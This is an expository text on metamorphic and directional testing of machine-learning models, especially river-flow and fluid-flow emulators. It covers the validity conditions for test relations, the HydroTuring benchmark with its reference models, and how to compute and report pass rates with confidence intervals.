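The historical record is the obvious place to find source cases. Reichert and colleagues chose 12 of the 671 catchments in an American data set, four from each altitude class. They took only catchments where all the main models had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency above 0.8 in the calibration period, because they were not studying the causes of poor fit. Each test starts from weather that really occurred in the catchment, so a failure matters to anyone who uses the model there. The tester would need a random sample to estimate how common the failure is among all 671 catchments, because these 12 were hand-picked.

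Li and colleagues generate the weather by computer for each run and record the random seed, the number from which the generator starts. No developer can have trained a model on these cases, and anyone can reproduce a failure. But the catchment is also invented, and they acknowledge that they cannot always tell whether a model fails because it violates physics or because the case is too far from its training data. *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* (Yang and Chui, 2021) examined an input's similarity to the observed data as one factor that may influence the verdict for that input.

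A tester can also start from a real case and enlarge the change step by step, as Li and colleagues do with their storms. This gives more information than a single pass or fail. For example, a model might pass up to twice the largest storm and fail at five times. The tester should compare each step with the one before it, because a rise at the first step can hide a flat response afterwards. The expected response must also stay valid at every step. A permanent 10% increase in rain may barely change the vegetation, but doubling the rain would change it considerably.

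Testers can use the result of each test to choose the next input instead of fixing the steps in advance. Zhu and Bayley (2021) do this in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*. They look for pairs of inputs that lie within a small distance δ of each other but receive different labels, because such pairs mark the border between two classes. A tester of the river model could search in the same way for the point where the model starts to fail. If it passes at twice the storm and fails at five times, the next test would use three and a half times.

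Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, automated the choice of relation as well. They used a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that picks one of several options for each case and learns from the reward. It received a description of an image and picked one of seven changes, such as blurring or rotating the image. The reward was 1 if the image classifier failed the test and 0 if it passed, so over time the bandit learned which changes were likely to cause a failure in which images. It picked at random in 10% of cases to keep exploring.

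A second bandit chose the angle of rotation, in steps of 5 degrees. A failure at 5 degrees earned 10,000 points, and each further step halved the reward, so a failure at 15 degrees earned 2,500. This steered the search towards the smallest change that caused a failure. The share of failed tests in such a search is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the algorithm is designed to find failures. Estimating that rate requires a separate random sample.

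Sharma and Wehrheim's method goes furthest in this direction, since it calculates which inputs should violate the expected relation. It first queries the model on many inputs and trains a decision tree to approximate its predictions. It then translates the tree into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that finds values satisfying the formulas) looks for pairs of inputs that break the relation. The method tries each pair on the real model. If none breaks the relation there, it retrains the tree with the new predictions and searches again.

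Their example is a decision tree for loans, fitted to five past cases in which a longer contract never went with a smaller loan. The tree reproduces all five cases, but for a customer with an income of $30,000 it predicts a high loan at a contract length of 9 and only a medium one at 10.

Sharma and Wehrheim applied the method to 90 classifiers, made by training nine algorithms on ten data sets. It found violations in 68 classifiers, while two methods based on random inputs found violations in 58 and 42. Two of the 68 came from an algorithm with a setting that is supposed to guarantee monotone predictions, and both random methods missed the violations in those two.

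Each violation is real, because the method confirms it on the model itself, but it may matter little in practice. The search covers the whole input space, including combinations of values that no customer or river would ever have. One confirmed pair refutes the claim that a model always respects a relation, but it does not show that users will encounter the problem. A tester could make the result more relevant by restricting the search to plausible inputs.

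The search can also find no violations in a model that has them, because the solver examines only the tree that imitates the model, and the tree can satisfy a relation that the model violates. In nine of the 90 classifiers, at least one of the random methods found a violation that the search had missed. All nine came from two data sets on which the classifiers had low accuracy, and the trees probably imitated them poorly.

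## Checking that the test itself is sound

A model can fail a directional test because the test is unsound. A river model that predicts more flow in warmer air may have learned the wrong response, but the catchment may instead hold snow, in which case the expected decrease in flow does not apply. The difference in flow may also be smaller than the error in calculating it, for example if the tester has to work out the flow from the water levels that the model outputs.

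*Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of a relation that does not apply. The program adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the relation states that multiplying both inputs by the same constant above 1 should increase the result. The relation fails for subtraction whenever the first number is smaller than the second. For instance, 3 − 5 is −2, but doubling both inputs gives 6 − 10, which is −4, so a correct program violates the relation.

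### Learning the conditions from the program

Duque-Torres and colleagues tried to find such conditions automatically. They ran the program on 100 random pairs of numbers, recorded whether the relation held for each, and searched the records for patterns. For subtraction, the relation held exactly when the first number was larger.

The same group (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a method called MetaTrimmer, described in *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations*. MetaTrimmer generates random inputs, changes them as each relation requires, and logs the violations. The tester drops any relation that fails every time and keeps any that never fails. If a relation fails on only some inputs, it probably holds under some condition that the tester still has to find.

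They tried six relations on 25 small functions. One relation states that multiplying a list of numbers by a positive constant should not lower their sum. It held every time for whole numbers from 1 to 50, but only 46% of the time for numbers from −15 to 15, because a negative sum becomes more negative. The researchers found these conditions by reading through the results. Duque Torres later automated part of this work in *Classifying, Constraining and Ranking Metamorphic Relations* (2025) by searching for patterns in simple descriptions of each list, such as its length and its count of negative numbers.

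MetaTrimmer infers the conditions for a relation from the behaviour of the program under test, which is a serious weakness for learned models. This is reasonable for a program that already works, and MetaTrimmer was mainly meant to provide tests for later versions of such a program. But a river model that always predicted more flow in warmer air would fail the lowland warming relation every time, and MetaTrimmer would lead the tester to drop the relation. For a learned model, the conditions have to come from knowledge of the real system.

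### Four conditions for a relation

In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the conditions before they run the test. (The lead author of HydroTuring is a different Li.) They test emulators of fluid flow, mainly MeshGraphNets, a type of neural network that represents the fluid as a mesh of points joined by edges and predicts how the velocity at each point will change in the next time step. The network was trained on simulations of fluid flowing past a cylinder in a channel.

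A relation has to meet four conditions before they accept it as a test:

1. There is a physical reason, or a property of the software, that makes the relation true.
2. The case satisfies the assumptions behind the change.
3. After the change, the boundaries of the system keep their physical meaning, and the tester can match the new output with the old one.
4. The tolerance is larger than the error of the measuring operator, which is the numerical procedure that calculates the quantity to compare.

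The screening ends in one of four decisions.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | All four conditions hold | Renumbering the mesh points should not change the predicted flow |
| Keep as a stress test only | Conditions 2 and 3 hold approximately | Mirroring the flow on a mesh that is not quite symmetric |
| Reject | A condition is false | Requiring air to keep a constant density when it is being compressed around a wing |
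| Defer | Evidence is missing, for instance on condition 4 | Requiring the predicted flow past the cylinder to conserve mass exactly |

The deferred relation shows why the fourth condition matters. The fluid in the channel cannot be compressed, so as much must flow into any small region as flows out of it. The tester checks this by calculating the net outflow from the velocities at the mesh points, which gives only an approximation. Li, Yang and colleagues applied this calculation to a flow whose net outflow was exactly zero and got roughly 1.34 on a mesh about as fine as the emulator's. Even a perfect emulator would therefore have failed the test with a tolerance of 1.

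The error shrank almost in proportion to the mesh spacing, so a finer mesh would allow a stricter test. On the existing mesh, the researchers could check only that the emulator's net outflow was no more than 1.5 times that of the original simulation. The emulator passed all 162 comparisons. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the emulator conserves mass, because the simulated flow may not conserve it exactly either.

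They rejected the same relation for air flowing around a wing. The density of the air varied across the field by a median factor of 2.25, so the first condition was false and better measurement could not have made the test valid.

The fourth condition applies to directional tests too. If the error in a margin can be as large as e, a negative margin shows a wrong response only when it is below −e. For example, a river model with daily output can date the spring flood only to the nearest day, so a tester could not use it to check whether warming brings the flood forward by six hours. When the tester compares flows taken directly from the model, the measurement error is usually tiny, and the first three conditions matter more.

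A violation can also be real but too small to matter. In an industrial case study, Duque Torres rotated the input data of an optimisation program, which should have left the quality of its solution unchanged. The relation sometimes failed, but most failures changed the program's error measure by less than 1%, and experts considered them unimportant. The tolerance therefore has to reflect what matters in practice as well as what the tester can measure.

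Applying the conditions still takes judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues had language models propose 25 relations without seeing the conditions, then had other language models screen the proposals. The screening models accepted four, kept two as stress tests, rejected 13 and deferred six. In a separate trial, three language models judged eight proposals and agreed barely more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.077, where 1 is complete agreement). That figure is unreliable because there were so few proposals and the models considered most of them valid. Neither trial included human experts, so it remains unclear how consistently specialists would apply the conditions.

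### The mirror test

If a channel is symmetric, mirroring the flow from top to bottom should mirror the prediction, with the sideways velocity reversed. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring the difference between the two predictions relative to the size of the prediction. A value of 0 means perfect symmetry, and 1 means the difference is as large as the prediction.

The emulator's real mesh is not symmetric. The cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre, and the mirrored points do not land on existing mesh points. The worst mismatch is about the length of a mesh edge. The exact relation therefore failed the screening, and the researchers kept it only as a stress test. They matched each mirrored point with the nearest existing mesh point and estimated how much error the matching alone would cause.

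In a first trial on ten time steps, the median difference was 0.737, about four times the matching error. The researchers then tested six trained versions of the emulator on ten time steps from each of three simulations, and all 180 runs failed. These failures are ambiguous because even a correct model should not give perfectly mirrored predictions for an off-centre cylinder. The matching error comes from the same asymmetry, so comparing it with the median difference cannot show how much of the violation the emulator caused.

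To settle the question, Li, Yang and colleagues built an artificial channel with a perfectly symmetric mesh and no cylinder. Each mirrored point landed on another mesh point to within 10⁻¹², so they could test the exact relation, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In the first run the difference was 1.10, larger than the prediction itself and about a million times the tolerance. They then ran the six versions of the emulator on three inputs each, and all 18 runs failed. This time the geometry could not explain the failures, which meant that the emulator had not learned the symmetry.

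They sort such results along two axes. One is the size of the violation relative to the tolerance. The other is the distance from the relation's domain of validity, which for the mirror test they calculate as

D = m / (m + 1),

where m is the worst miss of a mirrored point, measured in typical edge lengths. On the symmetric mesh m is practically zero, and so is D. On the real mesh m is about 1.04, which gives D = 0.51. Only a large violation with a small D counts against the model. If D is large, the relation does not apply to the case, and if the violation is within the measurement error, the test cannot decide. Other relations need a different measure of distance, so their D values are not comparable, and the researchers have not calibrated a cut-off.

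The emulator's ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. Its median one-step prediction error on the real mesh was 0.0216, or about 2%, while the median difference in the first mirror trial was about 34 times as large. This comparison is rough because the two numbers measure different things, and the result on the real mesh is ambiguous. The failures on the symmetric mesh are better evidence that an emulator can predict the next step accurately without learning a basic symmetry of the flow.

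The value of 1.10 does not measure how large the problem would be in ordinary use, because the emulator was trained on channels with a cylinder. An empty channel is outside that training range, but the relation still holds there. A test of extrapolation needs both conditions, because if the relation did not hold either, we could not tell whether the model or the relation was wrong.

### Valid tests that miss faults

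Even a valid, measurable relation may fail to detect a faulty model. Li, Yang and colleagues planted ten faults in the emulator's software, and their relations detected only five. One undetected fault set the sideways velocity to zero at every point, and neither renumbering the points nor mirroring changes a value of zero. When the fault skipped just 1% of the points, the renumbering test detected it in all six versions of the emulator, because the numbering determined which points were skipped.

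Multiplying the emulator's output by a constant, even by 4, also went undetected. The mirror test missed it because both predictions grew by the same factor, leaving their relative difference unchanged. A directional test that checks only the sign would miss it too.

Testers can check whether a test can detect a fault by running it on programs they have broken on purpose. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and Duque Torres used it to rank relations by how many broken versions they expose. HydroTuring makes a similar check compulsory.

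### HydroTuring and its reference models

In November 2026, Li and colleagues released HydroTuring, a benchmark of 37 physics tests for river-flow models. Of these, 24 concern conservation of water, seven conservation of energy and six conservation of momentum. Some examine a single run, for example to check that rainfall equals evaporation plus runoff plus the change in stored water. Another 18, including the warming and extreme-rain tests described earlier, compare two or more runs. The model runs in a sealed software container, where it receives the weather and catchment properties but not the pass criteria or tolerances. If it does not report the quantities a test needs, it gets no score on that test.

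Li and colleagues illustrate the need for such tests with two conceptual models fitted to the same record of river flow. One conserves water, while the other loses 15% of the water it receives. Their Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies are 0.97 and 0.93, and a widely used guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. Someone who looked only at the flow would have little reason to suspect the second model.

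The leaky model is one of HydroTuring's 59 broken reference models, each of which has a known defect. There are also 18 exact reference models, which obey the physical law that a given test examines. Before a new test can join the benchmark, it has to pass an acceptance gate with two kinds of checks:

- In a must-pass check, an exact model has to pass the test. If it fails, the test is wrong or its tolerance is too strict.
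- In a must-fail check, a broken model has to fail the test, and it has to fail on the criterion that targets its defect. If it passes, the test cannot detect that defect.

The 37 tests include 116 must-pass and 78 must-fail checks in total. When Li and colleagues reran all the tests on 2 November 2026, every reference model behaved as expected.

A broken model has to fail the criterion meant to detect its flaw, because a failure on another criterion could have an unrelated cause. One broken model calculates its stored water as whatever amount makes the water balance add up. It satisfies the balance criterion perfectly, but the stored amounts become physically impossible, so it has to fail the criterion that limits storage.

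Two other broken models imitate poor extrapolation. The first is a copy of an exact model with its daily runoff capped at 25 mm. It is correct in ordinary storms, but its runoff stops increasing in extreme ones, much like that of an LSTM near its ceiling. It is used to check that the extreme-rain test can detect a flat response. The second loses water only in conditions beyond its design range. Ordinary weather would not reveal the leak, so a test that checks each storm's water balance under extreme rainfall has to detect it.

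### How the reference models bracket a tolerance

The reference models also help set the tolerance. In HydroTuring's basic water-balance test, the unexplained gain or loss of water over ten years may not exceed 5% of the rainfall. The exact models have almost no error, and the leaky model loses 15%. Li and colleagues also ran the test on models that hydrologists use. Of the 22 models whose balance they could calculate, the worst had an error of 2.5%. Any tolerance between 2.6% and 15% would therefore have passed and failed the same models, and they chose 5% because it is a common engineering standard.

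The models under test set the lower end of this range, since the worst of the 22 would have failed with a limit of 2%. The exact reference models would have passed with a far stricter tolerance. The range shows that the verdicts do not depend on the precise choice of 5%, but not that losing 2.5% of the water is acceptable. The upper end depends on how badly the developers broke the leaky model. The gate proves that the test can detect a loss of 15%, but a model that lost 4% would pass.

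The same reasoning applies to the size limits in directional tests. In one reported run of HydroTuring's warming test, runoff in an exact model fell by 0.20 times the increase in potential evapotranspiration. A broken model that ignores temperature would show no change. The test requires a response of at least 0.1, halfway between the two.

The extreme-rain test separates the reference models less reliably. It requires a model to turn at least 10% of the added rain into runoff. Depending on the generated weather, the exact model turned between 56% and 100% into runoff, and the capped model between 1% and 22%. The capped model can therefore pass in some weather, which is one reason to run the test on several weather records. A limit of 30% would have separated these two models every time, but it might have failed a correct model of a catchment whose soil absorbs more rain.

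The gate cannot show that a relation holds outside the conditions in which the reference models ran, and most of HydroTuring's tests use the same invented catchment. For example, HydroTuring's rule that an added storm must never reduce later runoff passed the gate but may be false for a long river. Before applying the rule to such a river, a tester would have to check the conditions under which it holds, as Li, Yang and colleagues do for fluid flow.

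A failure can also come from the adapter, the small program that translates between HydroTuring and the model. In an early trial of a model that combines physical equations with machine learning, the benchmark did not supply a catchment property the model needed, a measure of seasonality. One reasonable choice for the missing value made the predicted runoff almost constant and changed two of the model's verdicts. Li and colleagues therefore treat each verdict as applying to a model together with its adapter.

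## Turning verdicts into pass rates

Testers usually summarise many verdicts in one number, the pass rate. It is the share of scored cases in which the relation held:

pass rate = passed / (passed + failed).

The violation rate is 100% minus the pass rate. For example, the satellite-image model that broke an expected relation in 47.2% of cases had a pass rate of 52.8%.

The pass rate covers only scored cases, meaning those that end in a pass or a failure. Li, Yang and colleagues allow four other verdicts in their tests of fluid-flow emulators: the tester skipped the case, the relation did not apply to it, numerical error was too large to tell whether the case passed, or the records were insufficient. A reader cannot tell from the pass rate how many cases received these verdicts.

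Some failures may also be caused by the relation rather than the model. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and found an average failure rate of 18%. When they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. If the same share held for all the violations, roughly 11% of the tests would have exposed real faults in the models.

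### The unit and the tolerance

The pass rate depends on what the tester counts as one case. One HydroTuring test checks whether a model's water balance closes in each of more than a thousand rainfall events. The model XAJ failed in 133 of 1,316 events, and wflow_sbm failed in one of 1,299. Their pass rates are 90% and 99.9% if each event counts as a case. But Li and colleagues require every event to be within the limit, so both models fail the test as a whole.

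Counting by time step can make a model look even better. Ten years of daily data contain about 3,650 days, most of them unremarkable. A model that responds in the wrong direction on 20 flood days and correctly on all the others has a pass rate of 99.5%, even though it may be wrong in every flood.

The pass rate also depends on the tolerance. Li and colleagues could calculate a ten-year water balance for 22 models. All 22 meet HydroTuring's 5% limit, but some would fail a stricter one.

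| Largest error allowed (% of rainfall) | Models that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 of 22 | 100% |
| 2 | 21 of 22 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 22 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 18 of 22 | 82% |

There is often no single correct limit. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only the last two as violations. It recommends that experts in the application set the thresholds, with stricter ones where safety is at stake. A tester who is unsure which limit to use can report the pass rate at several, as in the table, without running the model again.

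### HydroTuring's totals

Li and colleagues ran 32 models on HydroTuring's 37 tests, which makes 1,184 pairs of a model and a test.

| Verdict | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 474 | 40% |
| Fail | 131 | 11% |
| Not scored | 579 | 49% |

The pass rate over the 605 scored pairs is 78%. Three of the 32 models are exact reference models, which passed all 74 of their scored pairs. Without them, the pass rate is 400 out of 531, or 75%.

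In most of the unscored pairs (499), the model does not output a quantity that the test needs. In the other 80, the model and the test are incompatible because of an input, the time step or a lack of support for paired runs. Li and colleagues could not score 30% of the pairs for conservation of water, 84% of those for energy and 82% of those for momentum. As a result, 534 of the 605 scored pairs come from water tests, and the overall pass rate contains little information about the other two laws.

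Counting unscored pairs as failures would be unfair, because a missing output is not a violation. But leaving them out can favor models that output very little. Two models have a pass rate of 100% because they passed the only test on which they could be scored. They would rank above mHM, which passed 21 of 22 tests, even though mHM's result is much stronger evidence. Li and colleagues therefore always give the number of scored tests beside the share passed.

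Li and colleagues also compare AI-based models with process-based models, which are built from equations for physical processes. The AI-based models passed 98 of 133 scored pairs (74%), and the process-based models passed 302 of 398 (76%). They conclude that a model's class alone does not predict its physical consistency.

The 74% pass rate is a weak basis for statements about AI models in general, because five of the group's seven members are versions of the same network saved at different points in its training. Those five versions, which conserve water by design, account for 101 of the 133 scored pairs and passed 77% of them. The other two members are a model that combines machine learning with physical equations, which passed 15 of 21 pairs, and an LSTM for flood forecasting, which passed 5 of 11. If each of the three designs counts equally, the average falls from 74% to 65%.

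Li and colleagues also scored the groups on different tests. The LSTM outputs only river flow, so they could not score it on 26 of the 37 tests, including those that check whether the water balance closes. To compare two models fairly, a tester would have to use only the tests on which both have a score.

### Why HydroTuring has no weighted total

Li and colleagues report each test by name with its measured value, so a failure shows which physical law a model broke and by how much it missed the limit. They decided against combining the tests into a single weighted score because a score of 0.8, for example, would not show which law the model had broken.

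Weights can also determine which model ranks higher. The process-based model VIC passed 15 of 19 water tests and 1 of 4 energy tests. SUMMA, another process-based model, passed 7 of 19 water tests, 1 of 3 energy tests and its only momentum test. If every test counts equally, VIC leads by 70% to 39%. If every law counts equally, SUMMA leads by 57% to 52%, largely because of the momentum test.

HydroTuring passes a model overall only if it meets every criterion of every test that applies to it. Li and colleagues argue that a model that loses water in one kind of weather does not conserve water, however well it does in the rest. Of the 28 models with scores on at least five tests, only the three exact reference models passed overall. The overall verdict cannot rank the other 25, so readers still need the results of the individual tests.

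### How many seeds a test needs

A model passes a HydroTuring test only if it passes with every random seed, because a test with one seed can miss a defect. Li and colleagues used ten seeds to run the extreme-rain test on the broken reference model whose runoff stops at 25 mm per day. The model failed on six seeds and passed on four, so a test with a single seed would miss the defect 40% of the time.

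The actual test uses three seeds. There are 120 ways to choose three seeds from ten, and the broken model goes undetected only if all three are among the four seeds on which it passes. That is true of four choices, so the test detects the broken model with the other 116 (97%).

The 97% applies to those ten seeds. With new seeds, the chance of a miss is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%,

if the model really passes on 40% of all possible seeds. That share is itself uncertain, because it comes from only ten runs. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 17% to 69%, which puts the chance of missing the defect with three seeds anywhere between 0.5% and 32%.

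A tester needs many more seeds to catch rarer defects. If a defect appears on a fraction q of seeds, the probability that it appears on none of k seeds is (1 − q)ᵏ. To keep this probability below 5%, a tester needs four seeds when q is 0.6 and 29 when q is 0.1.

More seeds also make the test harder to pass. A model with a 95% chance of passing on any one seed has an 86% chance of passing on all three seeds, 77% on all five and 54% on all twelve. HydroTuring uses three seeds in 22 tests, five in 14 tests and twelve in one, so its tests are not equally strict for a model that fails occasionally. This doesn't affect a correct model if it never fails by chance, and the evidence for that is good. Three exact models passed the basic water-balance test on all 20 random seeds, and one of them also passed the extreme-rain test on all ten.

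### How uncertain a pass rate is

If the cases are a random sample, a confidence interval shows how far the pass rate might be from the rate over all possible cases. The textbook formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. It works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If a model fails ten cases out of ten, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, as if ten cases had settled the matter. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of language models, warns against this formula for small test sets.

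The exact method (named after Clopper and Pearson) gives a more sensible answer. Li, Yang and colleagues used it for their first trial of the mirror test, in which the emulator failed on ten time steps out of ten. The interval for the failure rate runs from 0.69 to 1.00. The lower end is the rate at which ten failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025.

Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a common compromise:

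(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the Wilson interval with the textbook formula for 30 cases and an observed rate of 0.88. The textbook interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval from 0.719 to 0.955, so the textbook formula makes the model look better than it should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tried several methods on small samples and also chose the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data.

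All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. The ten time steps in the mirror test were consecutive moments of one simulation, so the flow barely changed between them. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and for their larger trial they report only the count, 180 failures in 180 runs. If those runs were independent, the lower end of the exact interval for the failure rate would be 0.98. But the runs came from only three simulations, 60 from each. If only the three simulations count as independent, the lower end is 0.29.

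The truth usually lies between such extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in reading tests for language models, where several questions refer to one passage. It recommends clustered standard errors, which take account of how similar the results within each group are. A simple approximation for groups of equal size m is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

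where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With n = 180, m = 60 and ρ = 0.5, the 180 runs are worth about six independent ones. In the mirror test, the data cannot even reveal ρ, because every run had the same result. The tester would have to run more simulations.

For the LSTM that passed 5 of 11 HydroTuring tests, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.72. This interval is hard to interpret because the tests are not a random sample, and there is no larger population of tests whose pass rate it could estimate. Researchers wrote each test to check a particular physical rule, and these 11 are the ones that need only river flow as output. The interval gives a sense of how little 11 verdicts can support, but it would be misleading to say that the LSTM obeys between 21% and 72% of physical rules.

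A random sample of seeds justifies an interval for the pass rate, and that interval applies to the weather that the generator can produce. A random sample of catchments would also justify an interval, but the 12 catchments that Reichert and colleagues picked by hand do not.

### Margins and regimes

Two models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how badly they fail. In HydroTuring's basic water-balance test, evaporation may not exceed the potential evapotranspiration. The models RAVEN and SHUD both failed, with evaporation at 1.01 and 1.27 times this limit, respectively. A 1% excess could come from a small difference in how two programs calculate evaporation, but a 27% excess is harder to explain this way.

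In another test, the researchers withdraw 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years and check whether the model accounts for it. Of the 27 models with a score, 22 failed. Twenty showed no change, which suggests that they cannot represent a withdrawal. The other two accounted for only part of the water, with 83% and 29% missing. These two kinds of failure need different repairs, but the count of 22 combines them. The test produces a sixth of all the failures in HydroTuring, so leaving it out would raise the pass rate of the 29 ordinary models from 75% to 79%.

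For directional tests, the simplest remedy is to report the distribution of the margins, including the worst one. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) reports the average strength of violations at thresholds of 1%, 3% and 5%. For one image model at the 1% threshold, the average was 0.05 when the tester made a single change and 0.14 when the tester combined six. An average that covers only violations should appear with the number of violations, because one severe failure could produce a higher average than a hundred mild ones.

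A pass rate can also combine results from conditions in which the model behaves very differently. HydroTuring labels parts of a weather record, such as the days of an isolated storm, and scores some criteria separately for each part. A surplus of water in one season then can't hide a loss in another. Reichert and colleagues likewise report results separately for low, intermediate and high catchments.

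### Pass rate and distance from the training data

For extrapolation, the most useful breakdown of the pass rate is by distance from the training data. Suppose a model passes 891 of 900 cases inside the training range and 40 of 100 outside it. Its overall pass rate is 93%, but its pass rate outside the training range is only 40%.

A tester needs a measure of distance to make such a comparison. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed one for models that map environmental variables such as soil properties. They calculate a dissimilarity index for each new input in four steps:

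1. Subtract the training mean from each input variable and divide by its standard deviation, so that millimetres and degrees become comparable.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the trained model.
3. Find the distance d from the new input to the nearest training example.
4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training examples.

If the nearest example is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07. An index of 0 means the new input is identical to a training example in every variable that affects the model's predictions.

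Meyer and Pebesma then derive a threshold from cross-validation. They calculate the index for every training example, using only examples from other parts of the data as possible neighbours, and take the largest value that is not an outlier. New inputs below the threshold form the area of applicability, where the model should be about as accurate as it was in cross-validation.

An earlier version of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020), set the threshold at the 95th percentile instead. In its simulated example, where the true values were known, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71. But a distant input does not always lead to a large error, because the model may happen to continue in the right direction. Distance shows where there is little training data, and a directional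 test can then check how the model behaves there.

Meyer and Pebesma also plot the model's error against the index, using a window that slides from low to high values. A tester can do the same with pass rates by calculating the index of each follow-up case. The table gives invented results for 200 independent cases and a threshold of 0.6.

| Index of the follow-up case | Passed | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
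|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 114 of 120 | 95% | 90–98% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76–94% |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Above 1.2 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

The overall pass rate is 86%, but the table shows a clear decline outside the area of applicability. The tester has too few distant cases to say how steep the decline is. More source cases near the edge of the training data would help.

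A weakness of the index for this purpose is that it gives little weight to variables that have little effect on the model's predictions. If temperature has almost no effect in a river model, warming the air by 10 °C hardly changes the index, even if no training catchment was ever that warm. The tester can also calculate the distance without weights and report both values.

How the tester splits the data for cross-validation also matters. Consecutive days in one catchment resemble each other, so if the tester divides the days at random, almost every example has a very close neighbour in another part of the data, and the threshold becomes too small. If the model is meant for new catchments, the tester should hold out whole catchments.

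Finally, the index uses only the nearest training example, so two inputs can have the same index even though one has ten similar examples and the other has only one. Predictions for the second are probably less reliable. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) propose counting all the training examples within the threshold distance.

### Counting only disagreements in sign

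Reichert and colleagues did not calculate a pass rate. They wanted to compare how different river models respond to warming, without penalising differences in size that nobody could judge. For each pair of models they took the two predicted changes in flow at every time step and set the difference to zero if both changes had the same sign. They left out periods with very small changes, below 0.1 mm per day. They then squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root:

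D = √(average of δ²), where δ = ΔQ₁ − ΔQ₂ if the signs differ, and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented example with four time steps, in mm per day.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in model 1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Change in model 2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| δ | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

The average of the squares is (0.64 + 0.36)/4 = 0.25, so D is 0.5 mm per day. A simple count would show that the signs agree half the time, but D also reflects how far apart the models are when they disagree. At the first time step, model 2 responds twice as strongly as model 1, but this does not add to D because both predict a decrease.

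Reichert and colleagues averaged D over the catchments in each altitude class and over repeated training runs. D does not depend on the expected direction, so two models that are wrong in the same way have a D of zero. D therefore has to appear beside the comparison with the expected response.

### What to report

A reader can interpret the results of a directional test if the tester states:

- the relation, the size of the change, the tolerance and what counts as one case
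- how many cases passed, failed and went unscored, and why they went unscored
- how the source cases were chosen, how many are independent, and a confidence interval if they are a random sample
- the number of random seeds and the rule for combining their results
- the distribution of the margins, including the worst failure
- the pass rate for each regime and at different distances from the training data, with the distance measure used

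## Wrong direction: river-flow models under warming

Over many years, nearly all the precipitation that falls on a catchment either evaporates or leaves through the river. If no glacier is melting and little water crosses the boundary underground, the average flow Q is

Q = P − E,

where P is precipitation and E is evaporation, including the water that plants release through their leaves. If the air warms and P stays the same, potential evapotranspiration (PET) rises. As long as the soil holds water, E then rises too, and Q has to fall by the same amount. Suppose that 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm reaches the river. If warming increases evaporation by 3%, or 18 mm, the flow decreases by 18 mm, which is 4.5%. If the soil is already dry, evaporation cannot increase much and the flow hardly changes. In neither case should the flow rise, except briefly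 when a flood peak arrives at a slightly different time.

Several LSTMs predict measured flow very well but respond wrongly to warming. Some predict more flow, and others predict far too large a decrease.

### Accurate models with inconsistent responses

Tests with rain had already suggested that accuracy does not guarantee a sensible response. In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, Yang and Chui examined various machine learning models that predict the size of floods in Germany. Predictions counted as consistent only if they obeyed metamorphic relations, such as more rain producing more runoff. Yang and Chui found no correlation between accuracy and consistency.

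*Consistent with knowledge or consistent with observation* (2021), which also deals with German floods, reports that many models failed to predict a higher flood peak for heavier rain when the inputs differed from the observed data. There are usually no measurements for such inputs that would expose the error.

Part of the explanation lies in how hydrologists score their models. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, argues that measures of fit emphasise some aspects of a model's behaviour and obscure others. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is an example:

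NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − average)².

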